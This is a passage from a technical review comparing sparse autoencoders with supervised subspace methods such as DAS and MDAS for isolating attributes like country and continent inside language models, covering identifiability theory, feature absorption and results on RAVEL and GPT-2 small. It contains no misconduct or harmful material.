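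$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ almost everywhere}$$

$f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but each of its coordinates depends on every coordinate of $z$. Either could have produced the same observations. A method that separates the coordinates of $z$ mixes those of $f(z)$, and it is impossible to tell from the data which set is the real one.

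The simplest case is a pair of independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance. Their scatter plot is a round cloud, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent and normal. Counterfactual pairs can distinguish the original coordinates from the rotated ones. If a model's answer about the country depends on one original coordinate and its answer about the continent depends on the other, swapping an original coordinate changes one answer, while swapping a rotated coordinate affects both.

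Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones such as country and continent. They also stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. This requires a built-in assumption that leads the method to one solution, and a matching structure in the data that makes this solution the right one. When they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without labels.

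Huang and colleagues cite this work to explain the low scores of their unsupervised methods on RAVEL. But the cited experiments used variational autoencoders, which have no sparsity penalty of the kind SAEs use. The explanation therefore depends on whether sparsity is the right assumption for facts about entities.

### When sparsity is enough

Sparsity can resolve the ambiguity. If each factor is usually zero, many activation vectors contain only one factor and lie along its direction. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two active latents instead of one to reconstruct such a vector, so its sparsity penalty is higher.

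*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested this with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The features occurred independently, one in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered every feature.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE with the lowest loss recovers features in superposition exactly if they are independent and each is almost always absent. If the SAE also has as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. When features are less sparse, an SAE can reach the lowest possible loss without recovering them. In one of the paper's examples, two features point in opposite directions and have the values 1.0 and 0.8. They cancel to leave 0.2 in the activation vector, and the corresponding latents take the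 values 0.2 and 0.

The vector for "Paris" is far from this extreme because it carries several attributes at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a theorem with a milder requirement that limits the number of features in each data point, along with other conditions. It too warns that isolating features can become impossible if the data don't meet the conditions.

Other results concern only whether independent training runs find the same dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs will have nearly the same latents, up to order and sign, if reconstruction error is low, decoder directions that occur together in the data are nearly perpendicular, and both the latents' values and the combinations of active latents vary enough.

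The condition on combinations requires that, for every latent, there is some chance that two inputs share that latent and no other. Entailment breaks this condition. If Japan and Asia have separate latents, any two Japanese cities share both. A dictionary whose "Japan" latent includes Asia can satisfy the condition, so the theorem could apply to SAEs that consistently learn the combined latent. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for finding a model's true concepts.

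Standard SAEs often lack even this stability. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on the small language model Pythia-160M and matched up their latents. The matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, and the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% (intersection divided by union).

### An illustration with two cities

In a hypothetical model, the first coordinate stores a city's continent (1 for Europe, −1 for Asia) and the second stores its country (1 for France, 2 for Japan). Paris is therefore (1, 1) and Tokyo is (−1, 2).

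One possible SAE keeps the attributes separate. It has latents for Europe, Asia and country, with decoder directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Another SAE has one latent for France, whose decoder direction points towards Paris, and one for Japan, whose decoder direction points towards Tokyo. All the decoder directions have length 1, and both SAEs reconstruct both cities perfectly.

| | Separate latents | One latent per country |
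|---|---|---|
| Active latents, either city | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost for Paris | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| L1 cost for Tokyo | 1 + 2 = 3 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

The SAE with one latent per country is better on every measure in its training loss. But it cannot change the country alone, which would turn Paris into (1, 2). A mask over its two latents allows four swaps from Tokyo into Paris:

| Latents swapped | Result |
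|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1), which is Paris |
| France only | (0, 0) |
| Japan only | (0, 3) |
| Both | (−1, 2), which is Tokyo |

Swapping the one-dimensional DAS subspace along the second coordinate gives exactly (1, 2), and so does swapping the "country" latent in the SAE that has separate latents. The SAE with one latent per country contains all the information about both cities, but its latents are the wrong units for this intervention.

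Representing two perpendicular contributions of positive sizes $a$ and $b$ with separate latents adds $a + b$ to the L1 penalty, whereas using one latent for both adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is always smaller. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) uses this inequality to show that an L1 penalty favours combined latents over separate ones when reconstruction is equally good. TopK also favours combined latents, because combining two into one frees one of the $K$ places for another latent.

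The saving requires more latents, because it needs one per country, whereas three latents with separate roles could serve every country in the illustration. But the SAE loss does not penalize dictionary size, and a dictionary of 16,384 has more than enough latents for the 158 countries in RAVEL's data.

### Feature splitting and absorption

In practice, SAEs show feature splitting, where a general latent in a small SAE splits into several specific ones in a larger SAE. For instance, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". A mask can still isolate an attribute despite splitting. A country feature can include a hundred country latents, as long as none of them also encodes the continent.

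Absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce, is more harmful, because the specific latent then carries the general attribute too. Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the SAE loss. Let $f_1$ be a general feature, such as Asia, and $f_2$ a specific one that never occurs without it, such as Japan. Let both have length 1 and be perpendicular. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of Asia the "Japan" latent has absorbed:

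| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Asia" latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Japan" latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

For a Japanese city, the input is $f_1 + f_2$. The "Asia" latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the "Japan" latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$. It is perfect for every $\delta$. The expected L1 cost is

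$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of Asia alone. More absorption always means a lower cost. This proof lets the "Japan" decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, as in ordinary training, the cost for a Japanese city is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

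Chanin and colleagues then repeated their experiment with four features, but made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one. The SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer one's latent and still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Partial absorption still occurred when the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time. The common feature's latent then activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Attributes that are only correlated, such as country and language, could therefore be partly absorbed too.

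They found the same pattern in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter. They observed absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. These measurements cover only spelling, so they do not show how often SAEs absorb continents or countries.

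Absorption could also make generalising to new entities harder. If a latent for Kyoto has absorbed Japan, and Kyoto is not among the training cities, training provides little or no evidence about whether the mask should include that latent. A DAS subspace applies to the vector for any city, whether or not the city appeared in training.

Jin and colleagues attribute both patterns to sparsity penalties that treat each activation vector separately. They add a penalty, calculated across a batch, on pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In theory, this discourages absorption if the general feature is strong enough relative to whatever else the specific latent represents. This condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked in their own SAEs.

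### Concepts spread over many latents

Some attributes, such as latitude, vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface in activation space. An SAE could represent the whole shape with a small group of latents that act as shared coordinates, with many latents that each cover a small region, or with a mixture they call dilution.

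A small group can provably suffice if the shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by exactly $k$ decoder directions, reconstruction error is low, and every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. The proof also assumes an ideal method for choosing the active latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

The last condition is hard to meet for large subspaces. Among any 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.0135 in absolute value, so a dictionary of that size can satisfy the condition only for $k$ up to 37. Most of the DAS subspaces that Huang and colleagues selected had 512 or 2,048 directions. An attribute may need far fewer, but the theorem does not cover subspaces that large.

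In real language models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an accompanying article from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, gives the example of temperature, where one latent is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. If the SAE reconstructs well, its latents together still preserve the shape, but no single latent represents temperature. A mask that includes only some of the relevant latents therefore transfers only part of the source's value.

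### Whether an SAE could match DAS

An SAE could still isolate a single attribute. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that DAS found separate linear subspaces for country and continent in GPT-2 small. They argue that an SAE whose decoder directions span these subspaces could perform as well as DAS.

Spanning the subspace is not quite enough if the intervention is a mask. In the illustration, the "France" and "Japan" directions span the whole plane, including the country direction. The target can even be written in terms of the two cities:

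$$(1, 2) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-1, 2)$$

This requires raising the "France" latent to four thirds of its value for Paris. A finished mask can only set the latent to its value for Paris or its value for Tokyo, which is zero.

A sufficient condition is that the dictionary divides cleanly. Suppose that the decoder directions of the selected latents all lie in the DAS subspace, those of the other latents are perpendicular to it, and reconstruction is exact. Write $\Delta h$ for the source vector minus the base vector and $\Delta z_i$ for the corresponding difference in latent $i$. Projecting $\Delta h$ onto the subspace removes the contributions of the other latents and leaves the rest unchanged, so

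$$R^{\top}R\,\Delta h = \sum_{i \in F} \Delta z_i\, d_i$$

The left-hand side is the change that DAS makes, and the right-hand side is the change from swapping the selected SAE latents. The separate-latent SAE in the illustration meets this condition. The architecture allows such a dictionary, but its sparsity penalty was higher than that of the alternative. Experiments are needed to determine whether real SAEs come close to it.

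### What counterfactual training guarantees

MDAS has a more direct guarantee because its loss measures the desired result. If the loss is close to zero, swapping the subspace changes the target attribute and preserves the others on the training pairs. Nothing guarantees that gradient descent will find such a subspace, that the subspace will work for new entities, or that the model normally uses it. Non-linear alignment maps have even more freedom to fit the labels.

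A suitable subspace also has to exist. Suppose later layers read the country along one direction and the continent along another, and the differences between entities' vectors fill the whole space. A DAS swap can then transfer the country exactly without changing the continent at all only if the two directions are perpendicular. RAVEL checks only which token the model predicts, so an approximate separation may be enough. An SAE is less restricted because it can read along one direction and write along another.

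### The entailment objection to the Isolation score

The Isolation score requires the model to output "Europe" on the continent prompt even after a swap has changed the country of Paris to Japan, although a city in Japan cannot be in Europe.

One argument for the test is that a fact can follow from another in the world without the model deriving it that way. A model might look up country and continent separately, like a database with a column for each. Such a database can contain "Japan" and "Europe" in the same row, even though no such city exists. A model that infers the continent from the country cannot give both answers for one city, so the score helps distinguish separate lookup from inference. Huang and colleagues think evidence that two attributes are inseparable offers insight into how the model structures its knowledge. The DAS result in GPT-2 small shows that a model can sometimes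 give both answers.

The objection to RAVEL's criterion is that a good model of the world arguably should change its answer about the continent when the country changes. Huang and colleagues contrast RAVEL with MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two knowledge-editing benchmarks that do account for entailment. By that standard, a country feature that also changes the continent is correct, but RAVEL counts it as a failure. MDAS trains directly on the inconsistent labels, so it may find a direction that overrides a dependence the model normally respects. An SAE latent that combines Japan with Asia may reflect how the two occur together in the model's activations, but it scores lower on RAVEL as a result.

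How much this entailment lowers a score depends on how many other attributes the test includes. RAVEL has five city attributes besides country, so a country feature that always changes the continent too but is otherwise perfect would get an Isolation score of 4/5 and a Disentangle score of 0.9 when the two cities are on different continents. In Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment, continent is the only other attribute, so the same feature would score 0.5 on such pairs. Entailment alone could therefore account for a very low score in their experiment but only a small loss for the country feature on the full benchmark. The objection is weaker for pairs such as country and language, which Huang and colleagues also found hard to separate, because a French-speaking city in Japan would be unusual but not contradictory.

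## The first direct comparisons, on Llama2-7B and GPT-2 small

The claim that supervised subspaces isolate attributes better than SAE latents goes back to three experiments from 2024. Huang and colleagues compared the two on RAVEL with Llama2-7B, and Chaudhary and Geiger compared them on the country and continent of cities in GPT-2 small. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) edited the names in short sentences, also in GPT-2 small, and compared SAEs with a dictionary they built from labels. The SAEs did worse in all three experiments, though probably for different reasons. Makelov and colleagues changed their conclusion in 2025 after testing newer kinds of SAE.

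### The RAVEL scores

Huang and colleagues applied every method at the last token of the entity's name and scored it on the same test pairs. These are the Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types, from a single run of each method:

| Method | Labels | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (PCA) | Attribute values, for choosing components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
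| SAE | Attribute values, for choosing latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM on neurons | Counterfactual outputs, target only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM on neurons | Counterfactual outputs, all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs, target only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Counterfactual outputs, all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS beat the SAE by 11.5 points on unseen entities and by 18.8 points on unseen templates. The SAE in turn beat PCA by 9.1 points on unseen entities. The same type of classifier chose the coordinates for both the SAE and PCA, so the SAE's features were better for isolating attributes than the directions of greatest variation that PCA finds.

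RLAP and DAS both learn a linear subspace and differ mainly in their labels. On the Entity split, which tests unseen entities, DAS scored 7.7 points higher than RLAP and 7.9 points higher than the SAE. RLAP and the SAE both had attribute values as their only training labels, and they scored 48.8 and 48.6. RLAP is only one way to learn from such labels, but the comparison suggests that much of the SAE's deficit came from how Huang and colleagues chose its latents. A mask over plain neurons, trained on counterfactual outputs, also beat the SAE. The table has no row for an SAE with such a mask, so we can't tell from the table how much the SAE's score would have risen with better selection.

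### Changing the target and sparing the rest

The SAE's averages are no better than the score of about 50 that an empty feature gets, and some of its features were nearly empty. For 8 of the 23 attributes on the Entity split, swapping the SAE feature changed the target in fewer than 10% of cases. The best SAE feature for a city's language, for instance, had a Cause score of 5.0 and an Isolation score of 91.8.

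Averaging this breakdown over the five entity types gives the following scores:

| Method | Cause, Entity | Isolation, Entity | Cause, Context | Isolation, Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 51.1 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 48.2 | 83.0 |

DAS is better than the SAE at changing the target attribute, but it is slightly worse at leaving the other attributes unchanged on unseen entities and clearly worse on unseen templates. Only MDAS, which also trains on the other attributes, isolates the target much better than the SAE. Counterfactual labels for the target alone were not enough to isolate it.

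The averages mix features that change a lot with features that change very little, so it is more informative to compare the methods on single attributes. For cities on the Entity split, the scores were:

| Attribute | SAE: Cause / Isolation | DAS: Cause / Isolation | MDAS: Cause / Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 / 40.4 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
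| Language | 5.0 / 91.8 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 / 91.1 | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 |

The SAE and MDAS features for longitude have almost the same Isolation score, but the MDAS feature changes the longitude more than twice as often. For country, their Cause scores are similar, but the MDAS feature leaves the other attributes unchanged about twice as often. These two comparisons are better evidence for MDAS than the overall averages, because neither method could have gained its score by trading Cause for Isolation. Without the isolation loss, DAS scores only slightly higher than the SAE on country, with a Disentangle score of 57.0 against 55.2.

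The advantage of MDAS also depends on the type of entity. On the Entity split, it led the SAE by 20.6 points for cities but by only 1.4 for verbs. The MDAS feature for past tense had an Isolation score of 88.4 but a Cause score of 1.2, so it changed almost nothing. The DAS feature had a Cause score of 92.0 but an Isolation score of 11.9, so it changed nearly everything about the verb. Every verb has its own past tense, and a subspace that wasn't trained on a verb can probably transfer its past tense only by transferring the verb's whole identity.

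### How good the RAVEL SAE was

The SAE's training text suited the task, but 100,000 sentences for each entity type is little data for 16,384 latents, about six sentences per latent. One pass through the data took about 100 seconds, and later researchers have trained SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens. The low scores therefore come from an early, small SAE, and later benchmarks repeated the comparison with larger SAEs on newer models.

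Reconstruction error could also have lowered the scores, since Huang and colleagues did not add back the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. For cities, this damage must have been small. Every test run passed through the SAE, and with the features for language, latitude, longitude and time zone, more than 90% of the answers about other attributes stayed correct. Reconstruction could have spoiled at most the remaining 7% to 9%, so it cannot explain why these features rarely changed their targets. For occupations, however, the SAE feature for duties changed the duties in 4.0% of cases but disturbed 31% of the other answers, as one would expect if reconstruction itself was doing harm.

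### Feature size and layer

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of each feature, from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolation scores. MDAS had the best combination of the two scores, using about 4% of the dimensions.

The same trade-off explains some odd results for the unsupervised methods. For most attributes, PCA did best with the largest feature that Huang and colleagues tried. The classifier tended to choose the first principal components, which carry the most variation, whatever the attribute, so the features were hardly specific to any one attribute. The SAE feature for country scored high only on Cause, and the one for continent scored high only on Isolation.

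The scores also depend on the layer. In the early layers, the features that MDAS found for country did not work on unseen cities. The Cause score became fairly high at layer 8, and the Isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The Disentangle score was highest at layer 16, halfway through the model. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually separating a city's attributes as it processes the name. If so, a method can do badly at an early layer because the attributes are not yet separate there. The breakdown by attribute uses layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

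### Attribute pairs that resist separation

With DAS, intervening on the feature for any city attribute also changed the continent and the time zone. MDAS removed most of these side effects, but it failed to separate country from language or latitude from longitude. It did separate language from continent, so it can separate some correlated attributes.

RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS all had difficulty with the same attribute pairs, although they have different training objectives. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing one member of such a pair has "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects" on the other. This agreement is limited evidence that the entanglement is in the model, because all five methods looked for linear features at a single token and trained on the same entities. If Llama2-7B encoded a city's language partly at another token, or nonlinearly, all five could have failed even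 though the attributes were separable.

Latitude and longitude are less closely related in the world than country and language. Huang and colleagues had included them as a pair with a weak correlation but the same set of possible answers. Entailment cannot explain why the two change together. The shared answers might, since both attributes have numerical answers, but the experiments do not test this.

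The Isolation score partly hides such failures because it averages over all five other attributes. On unseen templates, the MDAS feature for language scored 90.3 on Isolation but changed the language in only 20.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for DAS. When two attributes are hard to separate, MDAS can apparently reduce its multi-task loss by changing neither.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

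Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask over SAE latents on counterfactual outputs, a combination missing from the RAVEL table. They also trained the same kind of mask over residual stream neurons and over the rotated coordinates of DAS, learning the rotation and mask together. Every set of coordinates used the same labels, which covered both attributes, and the same selection procedure. This removes the main confound in the Llama2-7B results.

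GPT-2 small is much weaker than Llama2-7B. Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in front of each question and kept only the cities whose country and continent the model knew. They also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token, which left 40. For each target they had 1,600 interventions, the number of ordered pairs that 40 cities allow. They split these randomly into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

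The four SAEs were already public. OpenAI's is a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. The two from Apollo Research were trained with an additional "end-to-end" (e2e) loss, which penalises the SAE if the language model's output changes when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction. One of them (e2e+ds) also has a penalty for changes in later layers. The scores below are for interventions on the country. "Knowledge kept" is the model's accuracy when it runs on the reconstructed vector with nothing swapped.

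| Coordinates | Layer 1: Cause / Isolation | Score | Knowledge kept | Layer 5: Cause / Isolation | Score | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 71 | 100 | 97 / 49 | 73 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 | 100 | 98 / 91 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 / 51 | 73 | 95 | 88 / 53 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 / 36 | 43 | 56 | 79 / 48 | 64 | 77 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84 / 24 | 54 | 67 | 66 / 22 | 44 | 84 |
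| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86 / 33 | 59 | 1 | 66 / 22 | 44 | 83 |

When the target was the continent, the layer 1 scores were 96 for DAS, 73 for the OpenAI SAE, 72 for neurons, 52 and 57 for Apollo's SAEs, and 45 for Bloom's. Choosing latents with better labels did not raise any SAE to DAS's score, and only the OpenAI SAE did as well as neurons.

Doing as well as the neurons may not mean much. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country copied 89% of the neurons from the source city, which is close to swapping the whole vector. The mask for continent copied only 12%. If the two cities are on the same continent, swapping the whole vector leaves the continent answer correct, and copying nothing counts as a successful change of continent. The 1,600 interventions seem to include every pair of cities, so many pairs would share a continent. If about half of them do, copying everything to change the country,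 or nothing to change the continent, would score around 75 without separating the two attributes. The neuron results fit this closely. Accuracy on continent prompts was 46% for one target and 48% for the other, and accuracy on country prompts was 96% and 97%.

The OpenAI SAE's results are nearly the same as the neurons'. Its mask swapped about 70% of the active latents for country and about a third for continent, and it got roughly half of the continent prompts right for both targets. So there is little sign that either the neurons or this SAE separated the two attributes. DAS got more than 90% right on both kinds of prompt for both targets, which neither crude strategy could achieve.

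### Damage from reconstruction and entangled latents

An SAE can fail in this experiment because its reconstruction erases the model's knowledge, or because its latents mix country with continent. The OpenAI SAE gives the clearest evidence of mixing. At layer 1, the model retained 95% of its knowledge when run on this SAE's reconstruction, and the SAE's Cause score for country, 95, was as high as that of DAS. The SAE fell short almost entirely on Isolation, where it scored 51 and DAS scored 93. The 5% loss in reconstruction is far too small to explain this 42-point gap, so the latents, or at least the combinations the mask could find, did not separate country from continent.

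With Bloom's SAE at layer 1, the model kept only 56% of its knowledge and the swap produced the right country in 49% of cases, so poor reconstruction could account for most of the missing Cause score. At layer 5, the model kept 77% of its knowledge and the Cause score rose to 79, but the Isolation score was only 48, about the same as for neurons.

The Apollo SAEs at layer 5 kept about as much knowledge on the country test as the other two SAEs, even though their mean squared reconstruction errors were around 2,400, compared with 644 for OpenAI's and 937 for Bloom's. Chaudhary and Geiger see this as weak evidence that end-to-end training preserves the information the model uses. The training did not help separate that information, and both Apollo SAEs scored 44.

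At layer 1, the model kept 1% of its knowledge with the reconstruction from Apollo's e2e+ds SAE, but it gave the right country in 86% of cases after a swap through the same SAE. If the reconstructed vectors had lost the country, mixing latents from two of them should not have restored it. Chaudhary and Geiger do not explain this discrepancy, which makes the "knowledge kept" figure for this SAE an unreliable guide to how much reconstruction lowered its score.

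The figure is also uninformative at the end of the model. After layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small, the model kept 100% of its knowledge with every SAE tested there, including Bloom's, whose reconstruction error was more than a thousand times larger than at layer 1. The model reads the answer from a later token, and no attention layer follows, so changing the city's token at that point can't affect the answer. Chaudhary and Geiger found that even DAS got worse after layer 7, because the information about the city had been moving to other tokens. Layers 1 and 5, where DAS still worked well, allow a fairer comparison.

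### What the small test set allows

The random split puts the same 40 cities in the training and test data. Chaudhary and Geiger chose it to give the SAEs their best chance, but it probably helps DAS more than it helps them. A full rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream has 589,824 entries, and there were only 1,120 training examples, so DAS could learn directions that suit these particular cities.

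A score of 94 therefore shows that a linear subspace can swap the country without the continent among these 40 cities, but not that the same subspace would work for a new city. The Llama2-7B results make it less likely that DAS merely memorised the cities, because the MDAS features for country and continent worked on unseen cities, though less well, with Disentangle scores of 74.2 and 80.7. Those scores come from a larger model and a test with four more attributes, so their difference from 94 does not measure overfitting.

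### Editing names in the indirect-object task

Makelov and colleagues used the indirect object identification task. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once (the indirect object), the name that appears twice (the subject), and which of the two comes first.

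Other researchers had traced this ability to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect which name is repeated and pass on its identity and position. Later heads use this signal to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. Makelov and colleagues edited the vectors inside these heads, whereas RAVEL tests the residual stream.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on the same task in another small model, Pythia-410M. Patching a fairly small number of SAE features brought the model's output closer to the intended one than patching principal components did, which matches the SAE's advantage over PCA on RAVEL. Neither method uses labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the SAE compares with a supervised method.

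For their supervised dictionary, Makelov and colleagues used averages. The vector for "Mary is the indirect object" is the mean activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the mean over all prompts:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

They computed a vector for every value of the three attributes, and approximated each activation as the overall mean plus the three vectors that apply to the prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, they subtracted one vector and added the other:

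$$h' = h - u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Alice}}$$

Like RLAP, this method needs only attribute labels. It works here because the names and their order vary independently in the dataset, so averaging over many prompts with Mary cancels the effect of the other attributes. Country and continent do not vary independently, so an average for "Japan" would also pick up whatever Asian cities have in common. Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares fit instead of averages when attributes are not independent.

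### A per-prompt search for SAE edits

An SAE has no latent labelled "Mary is the indirect object", so Makelov and colleagues searched for suitable latents anew for every edit. They took a target prompt that differs from the original only in the attribute they wanted to change. They then looked for at most $k$ latents to remove from the original vector or add from the target vector, so as to bring the result as close as possible to the target:

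$$\min_{|R\,\cup A|\,\le\,k}\ \Big\lVert h_{\mathrm{base}} - \sum_{i\in R} z_i^{\mathrm{base}}\,d_i + \sum_{i\in A} z_i^{\mathrm{target}}\,d_i - h_{\mathrm{target}} \Big\rVert_2$$

$R$ is the set of latents to remove, drawn from those active on the original prompt, and $A$ is the set to add, drawn from those active on the target prompt. Both sets were chosen by greedy search because an exact search would take too long. In the main comparison $k$ was 2, which allows the SAE edit to remove one latent and add one, as the supervised edit removes one vector and adds another. An edit counted as successful if the model predicted the same token as it did with the real target vector in place.

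This selection method is much more generous than RAVEL's because it can choose different latents for every prompt and uses the target vector to choose them. In RAVEL, a fixed feature for "country" has to work for every pair of cities, without access to the target vector. Makelov and colleagues also tested a stricter version, choosing latents by how well their activity matched the relevant name or order, as measured by F1 score.

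Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit can succeed even if the SAE hasn't separated the attributes. For example, an SAE could have one latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 93,000 in this dataset. Exchanging one latent for another would then replace the whole vector, and the output would be correct because the target prompt already has the right values for the other attributes. A good edit has high accuracy and removes about as little as the supervised edit does.

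### The 2024 result and its revision

In the 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs only on prompts from the task and others on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Both kinds had latents with clear meanings, but editing an attribute required changing fewer latents in the task-specific SAEs. Neither kind allowed as much control over the model as the supervised dictionary.

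Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published a revised version under the same title that added two newer designs, the TopK SAE and the gated SAE, both trained on the task prompts. A gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. The standard SAEs were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and letting them change more than two latents helped only a little. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, most clearly when the search could pick latents for each edit. An SAE with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so the search alone could not produce good edits from arbitrary directions.

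The change shows that part of the original gap came from the type of SAE. It also fits the theory, since training does not favor absorbing one attribute into another when they are independent. Makelov and colleagues set their TopK SAEs to three active latents, the number of attributes in the task. A researcher training a general-purpose SAE cannot match it to one task this way, and facts about cities are far from independent.

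Even when attributes are independent, an SAE can miss one that the model uses. In one attention head, the vectors held both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either affected the model's output. Makelov and colleagues trained standard SAEs on these vectors with a wide range of settings. The best SAE had a latent matching the indirect object for about 85% of the names, but no SAE had one matching the subject for more than about 10%. The supervised vectors for the subject were only slightly shorter than those for the indirect object. When they shrank the part of the activations that represents the indirect object, the SAEs found more latents for the subject. They use the term feature occlusion for cases where a stronger attribute keeps an SAE from learning a weaker one. This could happen at any site that holds several attributes of different strengths. A city's last token is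 probably such a site, but they did not test it.

They also saw the opposite problem. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious shared meaning. An edit that changes only two latents may miss many of the relevant ones.

A smaller experiment in the 2025 version tested TopK SAEs that had no task-specific training. The SAEs and the four-layer language model had trained on the same simple children's stories. In each test prompt, a child loves one kind of animal and one sport, and the text ends after saying that the child loves "both". Makelov and colleagues could use the supervised vectors to change the animal while leaving the sport almost unchanged. After an edit, the model ranked the new animal above the other five in 73% of cases, close to the 77% they obtained by inserting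 the real target vector. Changing two, four, six or eight SAE latents did not reproduce the full effect. The TopK design was therefore not enough by itself to match supervision, and the SAEs that did match it on the names task had also trained on that task's prompts.

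## Benchmark results on Gemma 2 and Llama 3

Huang and colleagues tested a small SAE and chose its latents with a classifier, so a better dictionary or selection method might have closed the gap to MDAS on RAVEL. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested both improvements, using SAEs trained on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens and selecting latents with a mask trained on counterfactual outputs. Supervised subspaces still scored higher. In 2026 a new kind of sparse dictionary came closer, although its developers did not run a supervised method alongside it.

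### A causal model of three city attributes

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a track for methods that claim to locate a variable inside a language model. The variables come from a causal model, a small program that states how the language model might solve the task. The program for RAVEL has three steps:

1. Extract the city and the queried attribute from the prompt.
2. Look up the city's continent, country and language, each separately.
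3. Output whichever of the three values the prompt asks for.

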